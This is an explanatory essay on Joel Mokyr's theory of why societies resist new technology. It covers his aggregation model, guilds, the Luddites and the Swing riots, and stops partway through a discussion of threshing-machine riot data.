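# Joel Mokyr on resistance to new technology, from guilds and Luddites to AI

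## How a society decides whether to adopt a new technology

Joel Mokyr, born in the Netherlands in 1946, is an economic historian who studies why some societies keep inventing and others stop. He took his doctorate at Yale in 1974 and joined Northwestern University later that year (Kulke, 2026, *The Optimistic Economist*). In 2025 he received half of the Nobel prize in economics for a historical account of what lasting growth requires. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical model of creative destruction, the process in which new products and firms displace old ones. Northwestern University's *Joel Mokyr wins Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences* (2025) lists Mokyr's three requirements for growth as useful knowledge, mechanical competence and institutions that favour technological progress. His work on resistance falls under the third, because new techniques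 create losers and a society's institutions determine how effectively the losers can resist.

Mokyr developed the argument in four texts of the 1990s. *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (1992) sets out the main claim and many of the historical cases. *Cardwell's Law and the political economy of technological progress* (1994) presents a simulation of how pressure groups can stop invention. Cardwell's Law, which Mokyr named after the historian D. S. L. Cardwell, holds that no society stays technologically creative for long. Mokyr wrote *Innovation and Its Enemies* (1996) for a January 1996 conference on Indian development. The final version cites news from April 1997, so he kept revising it after the conference. *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (1997), a draft from March of that year, shares whole pages with the conference paper but goes further on a few points, including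 democracy.

### Why opponents go outside the market

Economists usually assume that firms adopt a new technique if it passes a market test by making a better or cheaper product. Mokyr doubts that this describes much of history. He writes that few economies ever left the choice entirely to competing firms. A guild, licensing office, court or ministry usually had to approve the technique too. He therefore asks why an economy might refuse a superior technique even when it is free.

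Mokyr starts from what he calls the central principle of the subject, that "resistance almost always takes place through non-market mechanisms". That is, opponents use law, politics, guild rules, strikes or violence, rather than declining to buy or use the technology. He allows one exception, in which established interests have used market power anticompetitively to keep innovators from getting credit.

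People can show support for a new product by buying it, but those who hate it can only decline to buy, which has the same effect on sales as indifference. In Mokyr's terms, markets cut off preferences at zero. A weaver whom machine-made cloth would ruin has no more influence on its sales than a passer-by who does not need a shirt. The weaver can refuse to buy the cloth but cannot stop the neighbours from buying it, and their purchases are what threaten the weaver's living. Opponents can stop other people from buying only through a law, a rule or a threat.

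Decisions about technology also become political for two other reasons. Governments run or supervise much of transport, public health, infrastructure and defence, so changes there need political approval. People are also less willing to leave a technology to the market when it is new. They fear that a seller will market a product as harmful as asbestos and then disappear. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, created a lasting demand for official assurance that drugs are safe. Mokyr thinks the harm from such disasters is small compared with the benefits of medical progress, but he does not dismiss the demand for an impartial judge, given how little buyers know and how hard some mistakes are to reverse.

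Some people oppose the new technique that the market is about to choose because they prefer a different new one. For example, advocates of "soft" energy opposed large power stations. Such opponents use politics to change the direction of technology, and it would be a mistake to count them as enemies of innovation.

### Inertia and the problem of duds

Technological inertia is the tendency of an economy to keep its existing techniques even when better ones are available. Mokyr argues that much of it comes from people who resist rationally because they have something to lose, though writers have often blamed irrationality, fear of machines or blind attachment to custom. He argues that some inertia is also a feature of any complex system that evolves, even when no one tries to obstruct change.

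Techniques, like species, survive by being copied. Masters train apprentices, engineers write textbooks, and manufacturers build to common standards. Copying works only if most deviations fail. An appliance whose plug does not fit the socket will not sell, and neither will a car with its gears in an unfamiliar order. Mokyr draws the biological parallel from Alfred Russel Wallace, who likened natural selection to the governor of a steam engine, a device that automatically corrects departures from a set speed, and from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who described a cohesion among genes that makes large departures from an established body plan increasingly difficult. A system stops changing if it has too much cohesion and falls into chaos if it has too little.

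Some techniques are also worth adopting only once enough people use them, which Mokyr calls frequency dependence. He gives the examples of Betamax video recorders and IBM's OS/2 operating system, which he rates well above Microsoft's MS-DOS. Both failed because they were not compatible enough with what people already had. Neither failure required opposition from a guild or lobby. Engineers can sometimes get around incompatibility with what he calls a gateway technology, which has no equivalent in nature. An example is a converter between 115 and 220 volts.

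The analogy has another limit, and Mokyr's papers are not quite consistent about it. In 1992 he pointed out that heavy resistance discourages people from inventing at all, whereas a hostile environment does not discourage mutations. In the later texts he supposes that new ideas arrive at a roughly even rate and that inertia holds them back until a barrier breaks. This helps him explain why long quiet periods separate sudden spurts of invention such as the British Industrial Revolution. But if resistance also reduces the supply of ideas, a quiet period need not leave a stock of good inventions ready to spread when the barrier breaks. He offers no evidence to settle which view is closer to the truth.

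Inertia is useful because, Mokyr writes, most inventions are duds, and a society that put every hare-brained scheme into practice would suffer enormous losses, though one that never tried any would still be in the Stone Age. Nobody can tell a dud from an improvement until someone has tried it, so people who resist an invention can't know which they are blocking. Only historians, looking back, can hope to tell whether the opposition saved a society from a serious mistake or held back its growth for a century.

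Mokyr also gives an example of too little resistance. After the First World War, American aircraft makers changed their designs so quickly that they probably delayed a standard, mass-produced plane, and therefore cheaper flying. In the abstract of the 1996 paper, he writes that opposition sometimes comes from a lobby defending its income, but in many cases it may be "a logical and possibly even socially beneficial source of stability".

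This concession is compatible with the strong claim that accompanies it, that overcoming the built-in resistance is the key to technological progress. If every new technique meets resistance, the good ones must overcome it too, and a society that blocks them all will not improve, even if its caution was wise in particular cases. Enflo and Hassler (2025) make the point more bluntly in *From stagnation to sustained growth*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of the prize, calling openness to change a necessary condition of sustained growth. Mokyr was more cautious in 1992, writing that resistance was only part of the story because economic history contains no necessary or sufficient conditions for anything.

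### The aggregation rule

To show how resistance enters the decision, Mokyr reduces it to a yes or a no. A society uses an old technique, T0, and somebody proposes a new one, T1. Each of the society's *n* members supports the change or objects to it, depending on age, skills, wealth, education and tastes. An aggregation rule, or aggregator, is the procedure that turns these *n* opinions into one answer, 1 for adoption or 0 for rejection. Mokyr distinguishes three pure forms:

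- G_M, the market. Firms adopt the technique if it pays. People's preferences count in proportion to the money they spend.
- G_D, an authorised body. His examples are a parliament, a panel of experts, a court, a single dictator and a violent mob.
- G_V, a popular vote, such as a referendum in which each person has one vote.

Actual societies mix the three:

G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V, where α + β ≤ 1

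Here α is the weight of the market, β is the weight of the authorised body, and the remainder is the weight of the popular vote. The market decides alone only when α equals 1. Each of the three terms is either 0 or 1, so the formula, read literally, can give a mixed society a value such as 0.6, but a society either adopts a technique or does not. Mokyr therefore treats the weights as probabilities, or as the shares of cases that each arena decides. A society with α = 0.5 leaves half of its new techniques to the market.

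An illustration with invented numbers shows what the weights do. Ten weavers would each lose 30 from a new loom, and ninety buyers of cloth would each gain 5. The gains come to 450 and the losses to 300, so the society as a whole is better off by 150. The market adopts the loom, because buyers prefer the cheaper cloth. A referendum adopts it by ninety votes to ten. An authorised body that the weavers have captured refuses it. Now suppose that a society faces many inventions just like this one. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the popular vote has the remaining 0.1, and

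G = (0.5 × 1) + (0.4 × 0) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.6

so the society adopts 60% of them. If α = 0.2 and β = 0.7, then

G = (0.2 × 1) + (0.7 × 0) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.3

and it adopts 30%. The people are the same in both societies, and so are the looms, the gains and the losses. This is the point of the exercise for Mokyr, who wants to explain why some societies take to new technology more readily than others without assuming that their members have different tastes.

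The same example also shows why resistance is not always harmful. If each weaver instead loses 60, because the loom breaks up their towns as well as their trade, the total loss of 600 exceeds the gain of 450. The market and the referendum still adopt the loom, since buyers look at the price of cloth and a referendum counts votes equally, however much each voter would lose. Only the captured body now happens to make the choice with the better total, by rejecting the loom.

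In the original version of the example, the buyers could pay the weavers their 300 and still keep 150, and then nobody would have a reason to object. Mokyr finds that such direct compensation is rare. Someone would have to identify the losers, measure their losses and keep them from exaggerating, and the winners would have to organise themselves to pay. But he thinks welfare systems and farm subsidies in rich countries work partly as indirect compensation. Losers who are not compensated have a reason to band together and reduce α.

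That attempt belongs to the first of two stages. Society settles the weights, and then the chosen arena decides the case. Groups fight at both stages because they can usually guess which arena will favour them. The weavers in the illustration would lose both in the market and in a referendum, so their best move is to argue that new looms need a licence and that people who understand weaving should sit on the licensing board. If they succeed, the rest of the struggle takes place inside the board, through lobbying, expert testimony and bargaining over votes.

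How much of the decision is left to the market depends partly on the product. The market settled the change from dot-matrix to ink-jet printers, and nobody campaigned over it, whereas weapons and mosquito spraying are public matters from the start. Mokyr describes a huge grey area of private goods in between, where the market's share is open to dispute and tends to shrink if people suspect a danger to health or safety. A decision can also move between arenas, as when a parliament calls a referendum or leaves the matter to the market by doing nothing. Even within a single organisation, supporters and opponents can appeal to someone more sympathetic. When US Navy officials resisted continuous-aim firing, a new method of gunnery, in the early 1900s, the officer who championed it went over their heads to President Theodore Roosevelt and won.

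The formula is more useful for organising the argument than for making predictions. Mokyr never estimates α or β for a real society, and he admits that simple economic models may be hard to build here. The term G_D is also very broad, covering a court, a panel of engineers and a mob with hammers. One can therefore infer little from a high β about how many inventions a society will accept without knowing who makes up the authorised body and what they want.

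### Fluoridation and the choice of arena

Mokyr comes closest to testing the formula in a footnote on water fluoridation. American towns began adding fluoride to their water in 1945 to prevent tooth decay. By 1992, according to his figures, 62% of Americans on public water received it, but only 2% in Nevada and 16% in California. He links the low figures to the western states' tendency to decide the matter by referendum, whereas elsewhere elected representatives imposed fluoridation. In the notation above, the West gave more weight to G_V and the rest of the country gave more to G_D. The market played no part because households cannot choose what kind of tap water they receive.

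The gap is large, but the comparison cannot show how much of it the referendums caused. Mokyr adds that voters rejected fluoride partly because they distrusted big government. States where many people distrust government are likely both to demand referendums and to vote no in them, so distrust may explain both the rule and the votes. Isolating the effect of the rule would require comparing places with similar voters but different procedures, or studying one place before and after it changed its procedure.

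California moved the decision on fluoridation from local arenas to the state legislature, which was a victory for fluoridation at the first stage. A 1995 state law requires it in water districts with more than 10,000 service connections wherever outside money is available to pay for it, according to UCSF, the University of California's health sciences campus in San Francisco. But representatives can reject a technique as readily as voters can, and their decision covers a larger territory. LMT's *Oral Health* (2026), an article in a dental trade magazine, reports that Utah and Florida became the first states to ban fluoridation statewide in 2025.

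### Democracy and the size of the market

The weavers' loom won both in the market and at the ballot box, but the two do not always agree, because market outcomes depend on how much money is gained or lost and votes depend on how many people gain or lose. In another invented case, sixty poor people would each lose 5 from an innovation and forty rich people would each gain 20. The market adopts the innovation because the total gains of 800 exceed the total losses of 300, but a referendum rejects it by sixty votes to forty. Mokyr concludes from such conflicts that democracy and continuous innovation could be seriously inconsistent, and that democratic decisions may not maximise an economy's welfare in the long run.

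Mokyr knows that the idea that democracy could hinder new technology has a disreputable history. Sir Henry Maine and other nineteenth-century opponents of a wider franchise claimed that universal suffrage would have prevented the great inventions of the Industrial Revolution. The economist Albert Hirschman called that argument palpably absurd and said events had refuted it at once. Mokyr makes the much weaker claim that it is "not impossible" that democracy could, in some circumstances, be less hospitable to new technology than other regimes.

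In the 1997 draft Mokyr calls democracy's technological decisions clearly inefficient, but he adds that totalitarian societies in the twentieth century mostly did worse. He gives a reason in the 1992 paper, where he expects a centrally planned economy to resist change more strongly than a market economy because bureaucracies rely on routine and treat deviation as a fault. Slow decisions may also help prevent unrest. Mokyr cites the writer Barbara Ward, who thought that India's habit of modernising by consensus made a political explosion less likely, and he remarks that the fate of the Shah of Iran later supported her view. On this view, a referendum that delays a useful technique by ten years could still do less harm than a revolt against it, though Mokyr does not try to measure either harm.

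Mokyr says it is "by no means certain" that a society should make α as large as it can. If a new technique needs more capital than any private firm will risk, or works only if several firms adopt it together, the market will not adopt it unless a government intervenes. His example is France before the Revolution, where officials pressed reluctant entrepreneurs to take up British techniques and the Crown gave inventors pensions and monopolies to help them overcome resistance from the guilds. The authorised body there supported the new machines, but it was weak, and Mokyr judges that French opponents of new machinery succeeded more often than British ones.

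## Why workers, guilds and intellectuals resist

The weavers in the earlier illustration fought the loom because it would make them poorer, and Mokyr thinks most historical opponents of new technology had similar reasons. He therefore sets aside differences in taste and first asks what people stand to lose. Economists use the term "rent-seeking" to describe using politics to try to obtain an income that the market would not provide. Mokyr extends the term to include efforts to avoid a loss.

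### What people stand to lose

Mokyr counts five sources of loss: unemployment, lost capital, worse working conditions, obsolete skills, and damage to common resources such as clean air.

The economist David Ricardo's chapter on machinery is the best-known statement of the fear that machines cause unemployment. Mokyr agrees that machines can put people out of work for a time, but he doubts that they reduce total employment. Cheaper cloth leaves buyers with more money for other goods, and the makers of those goods need workers. Nineteenth-century Britain did not see the lasting rise in unemployment that Ricardo and the Luddites had feared, nor did rural Asia when farms mechanised in the 1970s. In the 1997 draft, Mokyr adds that workers watch their own trade shrink before they notice openings elsewhere, and that changing jobs is a burden. A weaver can therefore be right to expect a loss even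 when total employment holds steady.

Some losses do not show up in wages. During the Industrial Revolution, employers wanted standard products, from cotton cloth to musket balls, so they took away artisans' freedom to decide how to make them. Workers also care about noise, danger, who gives the orders and whether they have to leave their town. Mokyr expects them to resist unless higher wages fully make up for the change or they can find similar jobs without losing anything.

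New techniques can also harm people who neither make nor buy the product. Much of the environmental movement's opposition to nuclear power, advanced pesticides and very fast trains concerns such harm. Governments find it hard to limit a pollutant even when its harm is known, and harder when people dispute whether it does any damage.

### Why machine owners adapt and older workers resist

Mokyr finds that lost capital and obsolete skills lead to very different behaviour, although in both cases something that took money or years to acquire stops producing income.

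Suppose three machines make the same cloth at costs of 6, 8 and 10 a yard, and cloth sells for 10, just enough to keep the worst machine running. Their owners earn 4, 2 and 0 a yard. Newer machines then arrive that make cloth for 5 a yard, and the extra output pushes the price down to 8. The worst machine stops, but its owner loses no income. The other two owners each lose 2 a yard, so one would expect them to fight the new machines.

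According to Mokyr, owners of capital seldom resisted new technology, because they could buy the new machines themselves. Steam power threatened the large sums that owners of water-mill sites in Lancashire earned from their locations, but many of them bought steam engines. Resistance did appear where some producers could not switch. In eighteenth-century Norway, fishermen opposed fishing with multiple lines, which only their richer neighbours could afford to equip.

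This explanation is weaker than it looks. Buying a steam engine does not restore the value of a water-mill, and once everybody has an engine, competition will remove the extra profit. An owner who could block steam without effort or expense would still want to. But buying the engine lets the owner stay in business, which makes a long political fight less attractive. Mokyr's own cases also include owners who fought. Small shopkeepers in late nineteenth-century Germany, for example, persuaded the major states to put a special tax on department stores.

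A skilled worker has no such way out, because nobody can sell an old skill and buy a new one. Learning takes time, and Mokyr notes that it gets harder with age. Suppose a craft pays 30 a year. A new technique would make it worthless, and workers would need four years to retrain, at 18 a year, for a job that pays 35. A worker with 40 years left would earn 1,332 under the new technique and 1,200 under the old one, and so should welcome the change. A worker with five years left would earn 107 instead of 150. In this example, anyone within about 13 years of retirement loses, however open-minded they are. Mokyr remarks that their children's ease in adapting is no comfort to them. Early factories relied heavily on children and teenagers, who learned the work quickly and accepted factory discipline, while older artisans mostly stayed away.

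In principle, the winners could pay the older worker 43 to make up the difference. But losses are hard to find and measure, and the offer gives the younger workers a reason to object too, since only objectors are paid. Mokyr observes that workers who stand to gain from a technique may still resist it to secure a larger share. In the British cotton industry, unions often demanded concessions instead of blocking new machines, and the concessions made the machines less profitable. A payment meant to win consent can thus remove the reason for adopting the machine. Mokyr thinks large unions have less reason to do this, because their members also benefit as consumers. In Sweden and Germany after 1945, unions joined coalitions to raise productivity.

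### How guilds froze technique

Workers with valuable skills can best protect them by controlling their whole trade, as craft guilds did in much of urban Europe. Many guilds began as ways to share information, train the young, insure members against misfortune and protect a trade's reputation, and Mokyr does not claim that the guilds set out to stop progress. But he argues that over time many became conservative bodies that regulated "prices, procedures, and participation".

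An inventor who finds a cheaper way to make chairs normally profits by underselling other chair-makers. If a guild fixes the price of chairs, the inventor cannot undersell them but can still keep the savings, so price control alone does not remove the reward for a better method.

Guild rules on procedure specified exactly how members had to make a product such as a chair. Many of these rules began as honest attempts to guarantee quality. They were harder to enforce than price rules, because an inspector could check a price in the market but had to enter the workshop to check a method.

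Mokyr thinks guilds probably slowed new technology most effectively in the long run by controlling who could practise a trade. They limited the number of newcomers and made them spend years as apprentices and journeymen (trained workers who were not yet masters), absorbing the accepted methods. Guilds also kept the trades apart, so ideas could not easily pass between them. In the 1560s, three Parisian coppersmiths designed a better military helmet, but the armourers held the exclusive right to make defensive arms, and King Charles IX had to overrule them.

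Two later cases show how these rules worked against insiders and outsiders. In 1772, the master printers of Basel took legal action to stop one of their own members, Wilhelm Haas, from building a heavier press with metal parts. Mokyr points out that scribes' guilds had resisted printing in the 1460s. They failed, but the printers later defended their own technique more effectively. In 1855, the cabinetmakers' guild of Vienna sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a way to make furniture from bent wood, because he was not a registered cabinetmaker. The suit failed once his workshop received a special exemption as an "Imperial privileged factory".

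### Whether guilds helped or hindered invention

Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, disputes this picture and argues that guilds existed mainly to make training work. A master spent time teaching a beginner and benefited later from the apprentice's labour. Guilds held both to the contract, so that apprentices did not leave early and masters did teach. They also encouraged invention, largely without intending to, because skilled migrants carried techniques from town to town and inventors could profit for a while from a local monopoly.

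Epstein also doubts that guilds could stop technological change. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild. Where guilds controlled prices, he writes, they set maximum prices, which would not have stopped an inventor from underselling competitors. He grants that guild restrictions on output did harm, but says they were not universal, permanent or easy to enforce.

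Mokyr replied to a 1995 draft of Epstein's paper, and Epstein thanks him for his criticism in the published version. Mokyr sees no contradiction between passing on skills and resisting new ones. This seems right, because an apprentice can learn a method thoroughly from a master who forbids any other. He is more sceptical that guild secrecy protected inventors. Even if it once did, he writes, most authorities agree that reactionary forces eventually took over much of the guild system and threatened innovators instead.

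Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, gives more evidence for Mokyr's view. She reports that guilds set minimum prices, which contradicts Epstein, and that they shared their monopoly profits with rulers in return for enforcement. To the objection that guild rules were weakly enforced, she replies that a rule can do damage even when people break it, because illegal producers face higher costs and risk punishment. People also paid heavily to obtain, defend or evade guild privileges, which they would hardly have done if the privileges had no effect.

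On training, she points to women, Jews and other outsiders whom guilds shut out but whose work customers willingly bought. If they could learn the craft without a guild, guild apprenticeship was not essential to learning it. Wallis (2005), in *Apprenticeship, training and guilds in pre-industrial Europe*, also weakens the case for Epstein's mechanism. He agrees that masters and apprentices had reason to cheat each other, but finds little evidence that guilds prevented this.

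Ogilvie's most telling evidence compares places with strong and weak guilds:

- In Normandy, by 1782, 85% of cotton manufacturing and all of the woollen, glass, paper and metal industries were in small enclaves without guilds.
- Leiden restricted or banned textile guilds, unlike other Dutch cities, and introduced hundreds of new fabrics between 1580 and 1797.
- In England, the machines of the Industrial Revolution appeared in towns such as Manchester and Birmingham, which had no guilds, and not in the old guild towns.

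She concludes that guilds sometimes adopted or even pioneered new techniques but that their net effect on innovation was negative. The comparisons support her, though they probably overstate how much innovation a whole country lost. If ambitious manufacturers moved from guild towns to free ones, some of the difference between the towns reflects invention that moved with them rather than invention that was lost. The same movement is also evidence against Epstein, since few people would move to escape rules that nobody enforced.

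Mokyr's later work is kinder to guilds because it compares them with clans. In *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (2018), David de la Croix, Matthias Doepke and Mokyr model how craft knowledge passes from one generation to the next. Guilds do better than clans because an apprentice can learn from masters outside the family. Mokyr's recent book with Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini, *Two Paths to Prosperity*, also compares Europe with China. In an interview about it, Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), he groups guilds with universities, monasteries and self-governing cities as organisations in which unrelated Europeans learned to cooperate. But he has not withdrawn his older criticism, and says in the same interview that continental guilds heavily regulated and scripted training, while English apprentices could choose their masters in a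 competitive market and came out far better trained. Guilds can therefore improve on clans and still hold back invention compared with an open market.

### Victims and intellectuals

Many opponents of technology have no job or workshop at risk. Mokyr separates "the victims and the ideologues" in *Man Vs. Machine*, his review in Reason of Kirkpatrick Sale's book on the Luddites. Victims want to stop a particular machine that threatens their living. Ideologues, among whom he counts the critic John Ruskin, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse and Sale himself, object to some or all industrial development. Mokyr accuses Sale of attributing the environmental ideals of modern activists to desperate textile workers.

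Mokyr finds several motives among intellectuals. Some dislike change or think machines are unnatural, and some believe that technology dehumanises people. He has little patience with the nostalgia in these views, but he takes two other motives seriously. One is risk aversion, since nobody can know all the consequences of something new. The other is that those who use new techniques often don't pay for the damage they cause, as when early factories polluted the air. In the 1992 paper, he answers that some inventions turn out far better than anyone expected, and that technology can help repair the harm it causes. For example, modern chemistry produced the chlorofluorocarbons that damage the ozone layer, but it also gave scientists the means to detect the danger.

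Critics who want a different technology fit poorly under either heading, and Mokyr classifies them inconsistently. In the review, he lists Amory Lovins, the advocate of "soft" energy, among the radical ideologues. In the 1992 paper, he leaves out Lovins and the economist E. F. Schumacher because they favour particular kinds of technology and do not oppose technology as such. Leaving them out fits better with his own point that such critics are choosing between two new techniques.

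Some people reject a technique because they dislike the group that brings it. Jesuits introduced quinine to Europe, and Mokyr estimates that Protestant hostility to them delayed the drug's full acceptance in Britain by half a century. Oliver Cromwell, who suffered from malarial fever, refused to take it.

People who stand to lose from a new technology can also borrow the arguments of those who don't. Mokyr's example is the American meatpacking industry of the 1880s. Refrigerated railway cars allowed fresh meat to be shipped over long distances, which threatened established businesses. The industry pushed for the federal meat inspection acts of 1890 and 1891, supposedly to protect consumers, but Mokyr thinks the aim was to ward off the new competition. Such cases are a reason to ask who gains from a safety rule, though a firm with a selfish motive can still be right about the danger.

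### The Pandora effect

The case for caution about a new technique is strongest when a society cannot reverse its choice later. Mokyr uses the term "Pandora effect" for the fact that people can hardly unlearn a technique once they have learned it, even if they come to regret it. The new technique looks better than the old one given what they know today, but new information may change that judgement after it is too late to go back. People who foresee this may sensibly refuse a technique that looks attractive now.

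Whether society should adopt a new technique can depend on whether it could later return to the old one. In a hypothetical example, a new technique is worth 10 more than the old one, but there is a 30% chance that it will lead to a further technique that leaves society 50 worse off. If society cannot turn back, the expected value of adopting the new technique is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, and society should refuse it. If society could return to the old technique whenever things went wrong, the bad outcome would count as 0 instead of −50. The expected value would be 7, and society should adopt the new technique.

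Some opponents object to where a technique may lead. Mokyr mentions fears that organ transplants would create a market in organs and that prenatal tests would lead parents to abort fetuses of the unwanted sex. He considers such fears "not entirely misplaced", because people so often use inventions in ways nobody intended. He even suggests that humanity might be better off not knowing how to release nuclear energy.

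The argument is weak on its own because someone can imagine a terrible sequel to almost any invention. It also needs an estimate of how likely the sequel is and a reason to think society could not stop halfway. Mokyr has little sympathy for opponents of genetically modified crops, who in his view had no evidence that the plants were more likely to be poisonous than natural ones. His 1997 draft also contains a partial exception to the Pandora effect. The rulers of Tokugawa Japan ended the production and use of muskets because they wanted to keep a monopoly on violence. A society can therefore sometimes give up a technique if a strong enough government has a reason to insist.

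### Disagreement over small chances of disaster

Even people who agree about everything else may reach opposite decisions because they disagree about a remote danger. Mokyr supposes that some people put the chance of a major disaster at a nuclear plant at 0.1% a year and others at 0.001%. To see what this does, suppose that a disaster would cost 10,000 and that the plant otherwise brings a benefit of 5 a year. The expected yearly cost is then

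0.001 × 10,000 = 10 for the first group, and

0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.1 for the second.

The first group expects a net loss of 5 a year and rejects the plant, while the second expects a net gain of 4.9 and builds it. Building is worthwhile only if the annual probability of a disaster is below 0.05%. Even a century of safe operation would barely help determine which group is right, because the plant has about a 90% chance of running that long without a disaster if the first group is right and a 99.9% chance if the second is.

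People can also disagree about a technology when they agree on the odds of disaster. Someone who accepts the figure of 0.001% but considers the disaster a hundred times worse than its cost in money will arrive at an expected cost of 10 and reject the technology. In the 1997 draft, Mokyr attributes disputes about odds to heterogeneous expectations and disputes like this one to heterogeneous preferences. Better evidence can in principle settle a dispute about odds, but it cannot determine how much risk people should accept. He admits that the two are hard to separate in practice, though he cites repeated findings that people who oppose nuclear power tend to believe it is dangerous. He also expects fear of the unknown to be weaker in countries that adopt a technique after others have tried it.

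Mokyr's evidence suggests that accidents often fail to bring the estimates closer together. He cites the sociologist James Jasper on the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Americans were already turning against nuclear power, and the accidents strengthened their opposition. The French were building reactors and thought the same accidents confirmed their programme was right, while the Swedes remained undecided.

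## When resistance succeeds and when it fails

A group can have good reason to oppose a new technique and still be unable to stop it. In his 1992 paper, Mokyr listed three things that affect its chances:

- How much each side has at stake. People fight harder when a machine threatens a valuable skill that is worth little elsewhere, and innovators fight harder when they expect larger gains.
- How concentrated the gains and losses are. Everyone in a trade benefits from a ban on a machine, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. Small, close-knit groups overcome this more easily.
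- Which side the authorities take. This matters because resistance works through law or force.

Opponents usually have the advantage of being more concentrated, since most of the benefit of an invention is spread thinly over consumers, who seldom organise. Mokyr adds that a group does better if its members live near each other, work in an old industry and have organised before for some other purpose. A union that has fought for higher wages, for example, can use the same organisation to oppose a machine.

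The authorities sometimes have their own stake in a technology. The Roman emperor Tiberius, who had interests in glassmaking, ordered the strangling of a man who had supposedly invented unbreakable glass. Authorities can also work against each other. In eighteenth-century Russia and Spain, central governments promoted new techniques, but special interests used their influence with local authorities to undo the reforms.

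### From the gig mill to the Luddites

The gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth, threatened workers who finished cloth by hand. An English law of 1551 banned it, and Mokyr thinks the ban was effective until the last decades of the eighteenth century. By then the government had come to dislike such laws, and Parliament repealed the ban in 1809 after hard lobbying by both sides. The finishers still had their skills to defend, but they had lost the support of the authorities.

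In 1992 Mokyr wrote that industry "lost out and declined" where opponents of the new machines were well organised, as they were in the West Country, the wool districts of Gloucestershire, Wiltshire and Somerset. In *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?* (2020), he wrote instead that the region declined because its small independent producers could not survive mechanisation. The two accounts are compatible, because workers who kept machines out of their own towns could still lose their jobs to mills elsewhere that sold cheaper cloth.

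The croppers, Yorkshire's skilled finishers, began breaking machines in 1812, three years after the repeal. They joined the Luddite movement, which had begun in 1811 among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings and lace on hand-operated frames. The knitters broke wide stocking frames and lace frames, the croppers attacked gig mills, and rioters elsewhere tried to stop the power loom. Bad harvests, war and blockade brought unemployment and misery to the whole country between 1811 and 1813.

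The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites. An 1812 law made frame-breaking punishable by death, and after trials at York in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men.

### What the Luddites wanted

In his Reason review of Kirkpatrick Sale's *Rebels Against the Future*, Mokyr calls the rioters "simply frightened and destitute men". He finds no sign of an explicit ideology in Sale's own account of the riots, which shows people preoccupied with local grievances. He thinks the machines were a convenient scapegoat for hard times. But he does not call the workers irrational, because they believed destroying the machines would help them.

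Mokyr also calls the Luddites "little more than a historical hiccup" in the progress of industry, but he makes an exception for Nottinghamshire, where the riots seem to have slowed modernisation. Sale concedes that the stocking industry became one of the most backward in the country as a result. The delay did not save the knitters from poverty. Witnesses before a royal commission of 1833, quoted in Mokyr's 2020 paper, described them as pale, thin and hopelessly poor.

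The historian Eric Hobsbawm, in his 1952 essay *The Machine Breakers*, read such attacks as "collective bargaining by riot". In his view, workers who could not legally form a union broke an employer's machines to force him to pay better wages, whether or not they objected to the machines themselves. This reading fits the Nottinghamshire knitters well, because they earned their living on stocking frames, which dated from 1589. It fits the croppers less well, because the gig mill did their work. Mokyr partly agrees with Hobsbawm, writing that machine-breaking was sometimes a persuasive form of bargaining.

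Mokyr disagrees more sharply with E. P. Thompson, whose *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) argued that Luddism had a political side that came close to insurrection. Workers had asked Parliament to uphold the old laws protecting their trades, but it repealed them. Mokyr insists that politics was "only remotely involved". He is right that a grievance about frames does not amount to a plan for revolution, but the lobbying over the gig mill supports Thompson's account, since some workers tried to win in Parliament before they turned to violence. One would expect the same sequence from Mokyr's own theory.

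Evidence on wages also makes the workers' fears look more reasonable. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He named this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Mokyr writes in his review that textile mills raised the welfare of the average Briton by making cloth cheaper and better. Allen's figures suggest that most workers waited a long time for much of that gain. They do not show that machines held wages down, because war, poor harvests and a growing population could also have done so.

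Mokyr's 2020 paper gives more weight to these harms. It cites Paul Huck, who found appalling infant mortality in industrial towns and concluded that worse living conditions there had cancelled out higher wages.

### Why the weavers failed

Handloom weavers had as much to lose as any group in Mokyr's history. In 1834, a parliamentary committee estimated that at least 800,000 people depended entirely on the loom. Weavers rioted against power looms in the 1820s but did not slow their spread. Mokyr argues that they failed because the losers were more scattered than the winners.

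Weavers were hard to organise partly because of the history of their trade. Spinning was mechanised decades before weaving, so cheap yarn created a boom for handloom weavers, and anyone could enter the trade. Newcomers, whom a guild would have kept out, held wages down even in good years, and for many of them weaving was part-time or casual work.

Historians disagree about how much the weavers suffered afterwards. Hobsbawm wrote that they slowly starved as they tried to compete with machines, while Duncan Bythell was struck by how quickly and easily they left the trade. John Lyons, in between, found real hardship that lasted a single generation, since the weavers' children got work in a growing economy. Mokyr points out that a quick decline could still be harsh, because it left older weavers no time to adapt.

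### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers did better than the weavers, according to Mokyr. They rioted against threshing machines in 1830, in the name of an imaginary leader called Captain Swing, and slowed the spread of the machines. A likely reason is that threshing machines stood on isolated farms, where they were easy to burn, whereas factory owners could guard their looms. Concentration does not explain the difference, because the labourers were scattered too, and their riots reached 45 counties.

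Caprettini and Voth's *Rage against the Machines* (2020) gives the best statistical evidence on these riots. Labourers threshed by hand in winter, using a flail to separate grain from its husks, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. Caprettini and Voth describe threshing machines that ran on horse or water power, whereas Mokyr writes of steam threshers. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold.

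To find out where farmers used the machines, Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them, and consulted agricultural surveys. They compared the results with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of the others.

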